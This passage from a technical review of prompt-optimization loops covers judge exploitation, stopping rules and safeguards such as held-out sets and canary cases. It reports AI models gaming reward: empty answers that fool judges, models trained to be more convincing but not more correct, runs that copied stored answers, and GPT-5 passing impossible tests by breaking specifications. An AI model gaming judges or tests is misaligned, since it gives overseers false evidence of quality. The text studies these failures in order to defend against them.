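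Some experimental evidence suggests that optimizing a prompt finds fewer exploits than training the model does. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA and reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. One task rewarded the model for agreeing with trusting users' false beliefs but correcting skeptical users. In two of the tasks, no prompt from GEPA earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did.

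Prompts that produced frequent exploitation usually described the strategy in plain English, so a person could find it by reading them. But reading can miss some exploits. When a model removed the passages that described an exploit, the remaining wording sometimes still induced it. An exploit that the task model already uses without instruction may never appear in the prompt.

### Which errors a loop finds

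*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that compared answers with a reference solution. Responses with no content, such as isolated punctuation or a stock opening phrase, passed as correct up to 80% of the time with some judges and datasets. The researchers discovered the problem when a training run collapsed and the model began producing almost nothing but such responses. Newer proprietary judges accepted them less often, but still did in some cases.

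An error of this kind matters only if the optimizer comes across it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which error a model would exploit first during reinforcement learning. They multiplied how often the model produced each type of empty answer before training by how often the judge accepted it.

Suppose a judge accepts one type of bad answer 90% of the time, but the model produces it only once in 1,000 attempts. That type earns an average of 0.9 undeserved rewards per 1,000 attempts. If the judge accepts another type only 30% of the time, but the model produces it once in 20 attempts, that type earns 15, so training will probably find it first.

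In the main experiments, exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and this product identified the first error exploited in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. The researchers had added the empty answers to the model's earlier training because the model otherwise produced them too rarely for exploitation to begin. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a right answer seldom competed with the exploit.

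For a prompt loop, this suggests worrying first about the judge over-rewarding features that resemble ordinary good writing, such as a confident tone, extra length or familiar terminology. Optimizers add these features even without searching for a weakness in the judge. The rule may not fully apply to prompt loops, though, because an optimizer that reads the judge's critiques can edit the prompt once to request a rare feature in every output.

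Outputs that exploit the judge's errors can look ordinary. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. The same model judged the answers without reference solutions, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the acceptance rate stayed about the same.

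After training, the wrong answers were also more convincing to other models. Llama's acceptance rate for them rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. The judges did much better when they had to commit to their own answer before using the one shown to them. All of them had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so these rates probably overstate the problem for the strongest current judges.

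### Why judge-optimized prompts often still work

Prompts optimized without labels often raise measured accuracy, as the benchmark results described earlier show. Reward hacking can still occur, because a judge can recognize most improvements and still have exploitable errors. The outcome depends on how much room a task leaves for real improvement and how much for exploiting those errors.

Zhou gives a simple limit for judges that accept or reject answers. Let $a$ be the task model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The acceptance rate exceeds true accuracy by

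$$(1-a)f - am \;\leq\; 1-a$$

If a model is right on 90% of inputs, the judge can accept a wrong answer from it on at most 10%. Zhou's measurements after training fit this limit.

| Task and model | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without written reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Mathematics without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
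| Mathematics with written reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Factual questions, Qwen3-4B | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The limit is arithmetic, so it also applies to prompt optimization with such a judge. An accept-or-reject judge could overstate accuracy by at most 8.7 points on the navigation puzzle, where GPT-4o-mini starts at 91.3%, and by at most 56.6 points on Geometric, where Llama starts at 43.4%. A high limit doesn't guarantee exploitation, since a strict judge may accept few wrong answers. Zhou therefore multiplies $f$ by $1-a$ to estimate the risk before optimization begins, and this product ranked the tested settings correctly.

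A crude starting instruction also helps, because it leaves many real improvements to find, which makes $s$ in the earlier calculation large. If people have already refined the prompt, changes in presentation may make up a larger share of what the judge still rewards.

How much an optimizer can exploit the judge's errors also depends on the form of the output. On a multiple-choice task, an instruction can make the reasoning look more impressive, but the answer is still one of a few options and the judge can check it. An explanation, a summary or a legal opinion gives the optimizer many more ways to raise the judge's score without improving the content. In Wahi's compliance review, the large gain was in how the model explained its decisions about which clauses were faulty, and the decisions themselves did not become more precise.

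The way a study chooses its final prompt can also hide reward hacking. In PrefPO's benchmark runs, the labelled validation questions used for that choice would usually have eliminated a candidate that was better only in the judge's assessment.

Wahi's field report also describes an apparent improvement on a set of 100 contracts. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 contracts the optimizer could use and by 10.5 points, or two contracts, on the 19 it could not. The similar gains are evidence against memorization, but a model judged both groups and may have overrated the new outputs in each.

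None of the studies discussed here measured both judge reward and human ratings in every round of a label-free prompt loop, so it is unknown how often true quality starts to fall in such loops, or after how many rounds.

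## What convergence means and when to stop

People say that a prompt loop has converged when any of four different things has happened.

| Name used here | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Reward plateau | New instructions no longer raise the judge reward |
| Settled text | The optimizer no longer writes anything substantially new |
| Pool winner | The loop has identified the judge's favorite in a fixed pool |
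| Task optimum | No other instruction would have higher true quality |

A team wants the task optimum, but a loop can reach the other three and still return a poor instruction. Suppose a run on the ticket summaries ends with an instruction that asks for a confident tone and a closing sentence saying the summary covers everything important. No candidate has beaten it for eight rounds, and the last five only reordered its sentences. The team compares every pair in the final pool on 400 tickets, and the judge picks this instruction over each of the others at least 61% of the time, far more than chance would explain. The support agents, however, prefer another instruction in the pool, which asks for the error code. They would have preferred one that also asks for any attempted fix, but the optimizer never wrote it.

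Let $p^*$ be the task optimum, $p_{\text{pool}}$ the best instruction in the pool by true quality, $p_{\text{judge}}$ the one the judge would prefer after unlimited comparisons, and $p_{\text{end}}$ the one the loop returns. The shortfall in true quality has three parts:

$$J(p^*) - J(p_{\text{end}}) = \underbrace{J(p^*) - J(p_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{search gap}} + \underbrace{J(p_{\text{pool}}) - J(p_{\text{judge}})}_{\text{judge gap}} + \underbrace{J(p_{\text{judge}}) - J(p_{\text{end}})}_{\text{noise gap}}$$

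If the four true qualities are 0.72, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.58, the total shortfall is 0.14. The search gap accounts for 0.06, the judge gap for 0.07 and the noise gap for 0.01. More comparisons within the same pool can recover only the 0.01 from the noise gap.

### What the regret guarantee covers

Wu and colleagues describe PDO as converging on the Copeland winners of a fixed pool as the number of duels grows. They rely on a result that Wu and Liu proved for Double Thompson Sampling, the rule PDO uses to choose its duels. The result limits *regret*, the total cost of comparing instructions other than the best. Let $\zeta_i$ be the share of its opponents that instruction $i$ beats, and $\zeta^*$ the highest such share. If duel $t$ compares $a_t$ with $b_t$, the expected regret after $T$ duels is

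$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\zeta^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\zeta_{a_t} + \zeta_{b_t}\right)\right]$$

In a pool of 20 instructions where the best one beats all 19 others, a duel between an instruction that beats 15 others and one that beats 10 has a regret of $1 - \frac{1}{2}(\frac{15}{19} + \frac{10}{19}) \approx 0.34$. A duel between the best instruction and itself has zero regret.

For a pool of $K$ instructions, Wu and Liu proved that expected regret after $T$ duels is at most of order $K^2 \log T$. Since $\log T$ grows much more slowly than $T$, the average regret per duel falls towards zero, and in the long run almost all duels involve only Copeland winners.

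The proof assumes that the pool and the judge's preferences stay the same, so it would no longer hold if the judge model were updated during a run. It also assumes that the order of the outputs doesn't matter, which random ordering achieves on average. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, points out that no pair may be exactly tied. Two instructions that differ by a comma could be very nearly tied.

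Close pairs also weaken the bound, because each pair adds a term proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance of its win rate from one half. Suppose every pair in a pool of 20 splits 60% to 40%. With PDO's setting of $\alpha = 1.2$, the main terms of the bound add up to about $100{,}000 \log T$. Each duel adds at most 1 to regret, so regret after $T$ duels can't exceed $T$, and the bound falls below $T$ only after about 1.4 million duels. PDO's main experiments used 750, which is too few for the bound to be informative.

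PDO also departs from the original algorithm by never comparing an instruction with itself. If there is a single winner, every duel therefore includes at least one other instruction, and regret keeps growing in proportion to $T$. The change is sensible for a prompt loop because comparing an instruction with itself provides no information. The added regret is not a concern because only the final choice matters, whereas users of a search engine see the results of every poor comparison.

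The guarantee also stops applying when PDO adds instructions to the pool. Wu and colleagues therefore add the smoothness assumption described earlier, that small edits change quality only gradually. Under this assumption, variations of a good instruction are unlikely to be much worse than the original, but the best instruction for the task may still be very different from the current leader. They use this argument to explain PDO's efficiency and do not prove a bound for the growing pool.

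Even with a fixed pool of prompts and unlimited duels, the search is guaranteed to converge only on the prompt the judge prefers, because the win rates in the formula come from the judge's decisions. If the duels keep reusing the same 100 tickets, the search converges on the prompt the judge prefers for those tickets.

### PDO with a perfect judge

In Wu and colleagues' test with 20 instructions, described earlier, PDO found the best instruction by round 4 with a perfect judge. With Llama as the judge, it reached only about second place on Tracking-7 and sixth to eighth on Geometric. A random choice from the pool would rank between tenth and eleventh on average.

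The perfect judge had an easier task than any real judge. It always picked the instruction with the higher overall accuracy, whatever the two outputs were. A judge that could only mark individual answers, even perfectly, would probably need more than four rounds, because an instruction with a ten-point lead in accuracy wins just 55% of its duels, as calculated earlier.

The lack of progress on Geometric could come from the judge gap or the noise gap. In a run of 750 duels, each of the 190 pairs gets only about four on average. A team can tell which gap is responsible by running many more duels on the same pool. If the leader keeps changing, there were too few duels. If one instruction keeps winning but people still prefer another, the problem is the judge.

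### Models that stop editing and models that don't

Some loops let a model decide when the text is finished. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the instruction that accompanies every conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. In each iteration, the model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either saved the change or declared that it had converged. Each model had three runs with no assigned goal, three with the goal of becoming happier, and three with the goal of improving itself. Runs normally stopped at 20 iterations.

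Stroganov also checked a sample of the changes from the self-improvement runs. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old and new prompts, then judged the answers without knowing which prompt produced each one. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs that converged, of 9 | Self-improvement runs that converged, of 3 | Drafts rejected | New prompt better / old better / no clear difference |
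|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 0 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 1 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 44% | not checked |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 iterations, and it still didn't converge. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but about 30% of its distinct words were new in each iteration. One revision kept the same eight sections and replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic". Grok-4's later prompts, by contrast, were almost identical, and one of its changes only added "health literacy" to a list. Neither pattern brought a clear improvement, so the amount of rewriting is a poor measure of progress.

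Stopping early doesn't prove that a prompt is good either. Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first change, which was compared with an empty prompt. They made only six later changes in the self-improvement runs, of which two made the prompt better, two made it worse and two made no clear difference. In 631 notes and explanations from these runs, none of the six models considered that an apparent improvement might be luck.

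The evidence is exploratory. With three runs per condition, one different outcome changes a convergence rate by 33 percentage points. If GPT-5.1's changes had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would still occur about 23% of the time. The model also served as the judge, so the study has no outside standard of quality.

The convergence rates may not apply to a loop like SPO, which has fixed requirements and uses a separate verdict to keep or reject each change. The main lesson for such loops is that when a model stops on its own depends heavily on which model it is, so a builder shouldn't use that as the only stopping rule. SPO avoids the issue by requiring the optimizer to return a different instruction every time.

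### New wording without new ideas

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) studies how much variety a model produces when it repeatedly edits a short program for steering an agent around a grid. In each chain, a model made 300 successive edits, and the researchers kept every valid one, so no score or judge affected the outcome. They counted the distinct programs and the distinct structures, where a structure is the program's control flow without details such as left or right.

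The table gives averages over 30 chains for each request, all with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Request, paraphrased | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| Make minor but meaningful changes | 52 | 6 |
| Restructure slightly | 44 | 16 |
| Make exploratory changes | 269 | 140 |

In a related experiment, random edits without a language model produced about 270 programs and 143 structures, so the programming language allowed much variety. The model's chains of programs often fell into short cycles, and some alternated between two programs for most of the run. Similar requests could have very different results, which makes the effect of a new wording hard to predict.

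The number of programs and structures also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. Each model had only one chain per request, so the ranking is uncertain.

These numbers don't apply directly to prompts, because the programs used a very small language and the model received no feedback on how they performed. An instruction in English can vary far more, and a critique can suggest a change that the optimizer would not have made on its own. The tendency itself may still apply to prompts. Gurkan and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing of ordinary text often ended with two alternating versions. In Stroganov's study, GPT-4o's prompts also kept the same outline while the wording changed.

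A reward plateau can therefore mean that the optimizer has stopped producing new kinds of instructions, even though good ones remain undiscovered. Gurkan and colleagues suggest testing the editing request without selection. For a prompt loop, a builder can have the optimizer rewrite an instruction 20 times in a row, accept every version, and list the distinct requirements that appear. If only a handful appear, the search gap could be large.

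The request for small mutations is similar to the minimal-edit request recommended above for later rounds. Minimal edits limit how much a prompt grows, but they may also keep the loop close to one structure. If progress stops after the switch to minimal edits, a few rounds of full rewrites are worth trying before ending the run.

### Reading a flat reward curve

The incumbent prompt's judge reward stays flat whenever the judge rejects a candidate. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) points out that the curve therefore doesn't show how good the rejected candidates were. They could all be near misses or all be hopeless. A plateau can also end with another improvement.

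In a pairwise loop, the incumbent keeps changing, so a more useful curve shows each new incumbent's win rate against the original instruction on a fixed set of inputs.

Published curves usually rise quickly and then flatten. PrefPO reached 90% of its final performance within five of fifteen rounds, and its minimal-edit variant reached 85%. Singhal and colleagues tested prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts, and they counted a prompt as successful only if all 20 attempts passed. The starting pass rate was close to zero, so the early rounds had many easy improvements available. A prompt that already works would probably have a flatter curve.

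The PrefPO figure also combines 148 separate runs, so it can't show when any single run is finished.

### Stopping rules

The simplest rule is a fixed budget, such as SPO's ten rounds. It makes the cost predictable and keeps a team from stopping when the results happen to look good. It may waste rounds or end while the prompt is still improving, but a team that sees real progress in the last few rounds can extend the run.

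A *patience window* stops the loop after several rounds without progress. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *MAPRO*, use one to optimize the prompts of several cooperating agents. If $\Delta S_t$ is the gain in validation score in round $t$, their loop stops when

$$\max\{\Delta S_{t-T+1}, \ldots, \Delta S_t\} \leq \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the length of the window and $\varepsilon$ the smallest gain that counts. They suggest $T = 3$, then freeze the prompts and test them on held-out tasks. With that window, SPO's run on the navigation puzzle, where the judge rejected the first three candidates, would have stopped before its first improvement. MAPRO considers several candidates per agent in each round, so three rounds without progress are stronger evidence there than in SPO.

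Noise can also keep a loop running after it has nothing left to gain, because a lucky win resets the count. Let $r$ be the chance of rejecting a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent. If all candidates are of that kind, the average number of rounds before the rule stops the loop is

$$\frac{1 - r^T}{(1-r)\,r^T}$$

The table applies this to a loop with 25 comparisons per round.

| Patience | Accepting 13 or more wins | Accepting 15 or more wins |
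|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 14 rounds | 5 rounds |
| 5 rounds | 62 rounds | 11 rounds |
| 10 rounds | 2,046 rounds | 46 rounds |

With a long window and acceptance by simple majority, the loop may never stop in practice. Real candidates are often worse than the incumbent, however, so runs would usually end sooner. A window of five rounds with a threshold of 15 wins is a reasonable starting point, with a fixed budget as the upper limit.

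Yin and colleagues replace the window with a statistical test. It resembles the betting test in PACE, except that the evidence accumulates against continuing. For each input, let $X$ be 1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The test multiplies its wealth by

$$1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet and $\varepsilon$ the smallest average gain worth paying for, usually one point. A new series of bets starts in every round, so early successes can't hide a later stall. The loop stops when any series reaches 20. The starting round of the series with the highest wealth is the estimate of when worthwhile improvement ended, and the loop returns the incumbent from just before it.

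On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, this test stopped SkillOpt at round 4 of 40 and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.43% on unseen questions, compared with 82.00% for the full run, and the loop used 91.6% fewer tokens. Token savings on the three main benchmarks ranged from 48.4% to 91.6%. On one benchmark, the test also stopped the loop before a late update that exploited the evaluation.

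This test has two weaknesses. When every round is still worthwhile, it guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least 20 rounds on average, half of a 40-round budget. It also measures the average candidate, while the loop keeps only candidates that beat the incumbent. Suppose a candidate fixes five answers out of 100 and spoils 15. With the average of three fixed bets that Yin and colleagues use in one version, this multiplies the wealth by about nine, and two such candidates in a row stop the loop. Yet the loop would have discarded both and kept the incumbent. Since Hu and Tang found that most rewrites do harm, the test could end a run that is still improving through occasional good candidates.

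Yin and colleagues based $X$ on correct answers. With a judge, $X$ could instead record a win, a loss or a tie, but the test would then detect only when the judge reward stops rising, not when true quality starts to fall.

Deciding when to stop requires a signal from outside the optimization loop. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules on simulated runs in which a model was trained to maximize a learned reward. A rule based on separate evaluation scores detected 99% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Simpler rules, based on a plateau in training loss or on a fixed point in the run, either missed more than half of the runs with reward hacking or wrongly stopped 65% of the healthy ones. The simulation's designers decided what reward hacking would look like, so real runs may be harder to classify.

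A prompt loop can use the same idea with a second judge and a separate set of about 100 inputs. Every five rounds, the second judge compares the incumbent's outputs with those of the original instruction. If the incumbent's win rate falls clearly with the second judge while it keeps rising with the first, the team should stop the loop and go back to an earlier version. A drop of a few points could be noise, since a win rate on 100 inputs has a standard error of about five points. The final test needs different inputs, because these have influenced when the loop stopped.

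### Testing the end point

The final instruction deserves three further checks, each of which changes one part of the process.

To check whether the search has converged, you can run the loop two more times with different random seeds and starting instructions, then compare the three winning prompts on new inputs. If one clearly beats the others, the losing runs stopped too early or searched in the wrong place, and more restarts may find something even better. If all three are about equal, the shortest is usually the best choice because it is easiest to maintain.

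Similar results from the three runs don't rule out a large search gap, since the same optimizer may produce the same ideas each time. In Stroganov's study, the vocabulary about values overlapped more between final prompts from the same model (0.59 on average) than between those from different models (0.48). At least one restart should therefore use a different optimizer.

If a gain disappears when the instruction is paraphrased, it depends on the exact wording. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity to wording in prompts that extract information from medical records. It tested three paraphrases of each prompt and calculated the *flip rate*, the share of answers that differed from those given with the original wording. With 50 inputs, there are 150 answers to compare, and 30 changes would give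 a flip rate of 20%. Prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates, so high accuracy doesn't mean a prompt is robust to rewording.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues then optimized prompts for accuracy alone and for an equal mix of accuracy and stability. The mixed goal lowered the flip rate in eight of nine combinations of model and task. Averaged over all nine, the flip rate fell from 20.8% to 13.4%, while accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%. In the most extreme case, Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate on a yes-or-no task fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. A prompt that always produces the same answer has a flip rate of zero, so stability is only useful alongside accuracy. Each run used just 50 examples, so small differences are unreliable.

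Flip rates suit tasks with fixed answers. For summaries, a judge can compare the outputs of the final instruction with those of its paraphrases. In both cases, it helps to run the unchanged instruction twice first, because some answers will differ even without a paraphrase. Comparing paraphrases won't reliably detect reward hacking, because a request for a closing sentence that praises the summary will have much the same effect in any wording.

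PDO kept its lead over SPO when other models rescored the outputs, but a team also needs to know whether another judge would choose the same instruction. The easiest way to check is to have a judge from a different model family rank the final incumbent, the original instruction and the strongest rejected candidates. If both judges choose the same instruction, the choice is less likely to depend on one model's preferences, though the judges may share a bias. If they disagree, the team can ask people who know the task to compare the two instructions' outputs blind on 100 or more new inputs. If those people find no clear difference, the shorter instruction is the sensible choice.

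## Safeguards for a loop that runs unattended

A person who reads every new prompt may notice a missing rubric or a line written only to raise the judge's score. An unattended loop needs other ways to stop such changes. Wahi built the PROCTOR system after the production failures described earlier. It treats a model's approval of a change as advice and accepts or rejects the change based on fixed rules and test results.

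### Separate roles

PROCTOR splits the optimizer's work among three model roles and a coordinating agent.

| Role | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Diagnoses why training cases failed | Can't propose wording |
| Optimizer | Drafts a small patch to the prompt | Can't run tests or apply the patch |
| Reviewer, which Wahi calls the Teacher | Approves or rejects the patch | Can't edit or apply it |
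| Coordinator | Runs tests, applies patches, keeps records | Can apply only patches that passed the fixed checks and the review |

The first three roles have no access to files, so they can't look up stored answers. They also start fresh each round, and all lasting changes go into the prompt and a scorecard that people can read.

### Checks on the text of a change

Before the reviewer reads a patch, ordinary code checks it. The coordinator rejects the patch if any of these is true:

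- It adds more than one example.
- It makes more than two edits to the instructions. The limit rises to five if the Critic has called for a larger restructuring.
- It tells the task model to read files, search, run commands or call outside services.
- The patched prompt no longer parses, or its declared output format has changed.

The reviewer can't overrule a rejection. The last check exists because an edit changed the requested output from a single object to a list. The task model's answers were correct, but the scoring program crashed on the new format.

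The reviewer then checks what code can't, such as whether a new rule will hold for other cases. It rejects text that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. Specific numbers are harder to assess. A rule that error codes have four digits is sound if it comes from the product manual, but the optimizer may have generalized it from three tickets. The wording is the same either way, so the reviewer needs the rule's source.

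The position of a rule can matter as well. Four of Wahi's cases timed out because the prompt told the model to read a file it couldn't open. Adding an exception below that instruction fixed two of them. Putting nearly the same exception above the instruction and marking it as taking priority fixed all four. A reviewer should therefore check for older rules that contradict the new one.

### Re-evaluation and the held-out set

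After applying a patch, the coordinator reruns the training cases and keeps the patch only if the pass rate has not fallen. If the rate has fallen, the Critic examines the newly failed cases and the Optimizer tries to repair the patch. After three failed attempts, the coordinator restores the last good prompt. This rule keeps patches that leave the pass rate unchanged, so it needs the margins discussed earlier if noise is a concern.

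Re-evaluation is also the safeguard that weakens most without labels. Most of Wahi's document-review suites had human decisions to compare with the outputs. In a label-free loop, the judge supplies the pass rate, so a patch that raises the judge's scores without improving the outputs will pass.

PROCTOR sets aside about a fifth of the cases before the first round and never changes the split. The three model roles receive nothing from this held-out set. The coordinator reads only its overall pass rate, and raises a warning if the training rate rises while the held-out rate doesn't. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set. In most other suites, the set has four to eight cases, so the check can reveal a collapse but little else, because a single case moves the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points.

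### A case no honest system can pass

An authoring mistake in one contract case required the model to flag a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading would produce that answer, but the runs that copied stored answers passed the case. PROCTOR now deliberately includes such cases, called canaries. A perfect score stops the loop for an audit, because it means the model passed the canaries too.

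One canary is enough to catch a model that copies every answer, but it can easily miss a model that cheats occasionally. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered software tests to contradict the written specification, so a model could pass only by violating the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set of multi-file problems, but only 2.9% in a simpler set. If a model cheats on 2.9% of cases, independently of one another, one canary would catch it 3% of the time and twenty would catch it 44% of the time.

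A canary also needs testing, because it may be passable. For the multi-file problems, Zhong and colleagues ran the original correct solution and an empty solution against each altered test. They removed any test that either solution passed, 8.8% of the tests in one version and 3.4% in another.

For the ticket summaries, a canary could be a ticket without an error code, paired with a requirement that the summary state the code. If the judge passes the summary, either the task model invented a code or the judge ignored the requirement. The Critic must not receive this ticket among the failures, or the Optimizer may write a rule that encourages the task model to invent codes.

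Giving a model an acceptable way to stop also helps. When Zhong and colleagues let models report a faulty task to a person and quit, the cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A prompt loop could similarly let the optimizer leave the prompt unchanged and report that two requirements conflict.

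### PROCTOR's record

Over about fifty rounds on ten suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The patch told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The task model passed an unpassable case | 1 |

The reviewer approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate. This is a good reason to re-evaluate patches rather than trust a model's reading of them.

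The evidence for the text checks is weaker. Both patches with too many examples arose because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one. A person caught the placeholder. That leaves three patches that the checks clearly stopped for a good reason.

On the largest suite, the 100 contracts described earlier, the held-out gain was a net two cases. If only two results changed, both would improve by chance one time in four. The safeguards rejected nothing during that run, so the gain is not evidence that they help.

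Diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used only about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite used about 45 million. Wahi reports no comparison with an ordinary loop, so it is unknown whether PROCTOR produces better prompts or whether re-evaluation alone would have done as well.

Wahi lists three kinds of failure that no fixed check addresses. First, the judge can misjudge severity. In one case, a contract contained both an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon, and the judge failed the task model for flagging the term but not the semicolon. Second, the judge can reject a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference. Third, the judge can be too lenient. Wahi proposes capping the score once a serious fault is confirmed to prevent this leniency, but has not tested the cap.

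The reviewer is also a model and can make the same mistakes. The Optimizer retains the reviewer's objections across the three attempts, so a patch that passes on the third may have improved or may only be more acceptable to the reviewer.

### Changing the judge during a run

A fixed judge keeps scores comparable, but the loop can exploit the same error in every round. Correcting the judge removes that error, but the old scores can no longer be compared with new ones. Suppose the current ticket prompt scores 0.70, the team changes the judge's criteria, and a new candidate then scores 0.78. The candidate may still be worse, because the current prompt might score 0.80 under the new criteria. The loop has to rescore the current prompt before it can compare the two.

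*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats adapting a prompt to a fixed judge and adapting the prompt and judge together as separate processes, where a defense against one may not control the other. The main danger in changing both is that the score also rises when the judge becomes more lenient.

*DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a loop that revised both a document of advice for the task model and the instructions for writing scoring rubrics. One version kept any change that raised the score. In the DecoEvo version, a rubric change had to cover a missing requirement or separate answers that the old rubric had scored almost equally. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, measured against criteria hidden from the loop.

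| Model | No optimization | SkillOpt, with a fixed objective | Rubric changes chosen by score | DecoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 65.0 |

Choosing rubrics by score did worse than SkillOpt with all three models, and with GPT-4o it also did worse than no optimization. DecoEvo did best, but each run used one model for every role, so its audits could miss the same errors as the judge.

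A stricter safeguard is to change the judge only at set points. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) divides the search for better AI agents into periods and freezes the judge within each one. At the end of a period, a new judge replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a fixed set of labelled examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old judge.

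If each judge's measured accuracy on those examples is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy, the new judge can be at most $2\eta$ worse than the old one. With 100 labelled pairs and an accuracy near 80%, $\eta$ is about eight points, so a replacement could still be about 16 points worse. The labelled set can also become outdated as the loop produces new kinds of output. Iacob and colleagues partly address this in some experiments by adding outputs that the old judge accepted and rewarding new judges for rejecting them.

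*Elmes* (2026) describes a check for drift that takes less work: freeze a few outputs after the first round and rescore them with each later version of the judge. Its rollback rule is less safe because it keeps the prompts with the highest average score, which could favor a judge that has become lenient. *JET* (2026) avoids the problem by improving the judge on labelled data before freezing it for the whole run. This is the simplest choice for a prompt loop, with a planned restart if the judge proves faulty.

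### MAGE's anchored judge

Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, blends a fixed judge with one that adapts. In round $t$, the score is

$$E_t = \alpha_t E^{\text{fix}} + (1-\alpha_t)E_t^{\text{adp}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 0.8 \times 0.7^t$$

The fixed judge acts as an anchor, but its weight falls from 56% in round 1 to 27% in round 3 and 2% in round 10.

Singh's proof that the total distance between the blended and fixed judges stays bounded however long the loop runs contains an error. The proof assumes that the adaptive judge is never more than $\epsilon$ from the fixed one, and it applies a limit of $(1-\alpha_0)\epsilon$ to every round, though that limit holds only at the start. The formula above gives a limit of $(1-\alpha_t)\epsilon$, which approaches $\epsilon$ as the anchor fades. Summed from round 0 to round 10, the printed limit is about $0.65\epsilon$, while the correct one is about $8.4\epsilon$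 and keeps growing with more rounds. Even a correct bound would only limit the distance from the fixed judge, which may itself be wrong.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, 30 labelled training questions, 50 test questions and three rounds. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation over five runs.

| Prompt or method | Hard arithmetic | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 62.4 ± 2.7 | – |
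| Hand-written step-by-step prompt | 70.0 ± 2.5 | – |
| GEPA | 34.0 ± 7.0 | 79.2 ± 2.4 |
| GEPA with the anchored judge | 35.5 ± 2.8 | 81.6 ± 2.9 |
| Full MAGE | 46.4 ± 7.3 | 80.0 ± 4.6 |

On arithmetic, adding the anchored judge cut the spread from 7.0 to 2.8 points, but with five runs each, that difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level. On logical deduction, the spread was slightly larger than GEPA's. The evidence that the anchored judge improves stability is therefore weak. The tasks also had labels, so the results don't show how an anchored judge would behave in a label-free loop.

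Every version of MAGE that Singh tested on arithmetic scored below the starting prompt. A final comparison with the starting prompt on held-out questions would have ruled them all out. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the starting prompt scored 62.4% on the test but only about 33% on the training questions, a surprisingly large difference.

### Updating the judge from human feedback

A judge can also become less accurate because its inputs change. *PromptOps* rewrites a judge's prompt as human ratings accumulate. Its experiments used online shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The judge rated 500 turns in sequence, and the mix of ratings changed abruptly after turn 214.

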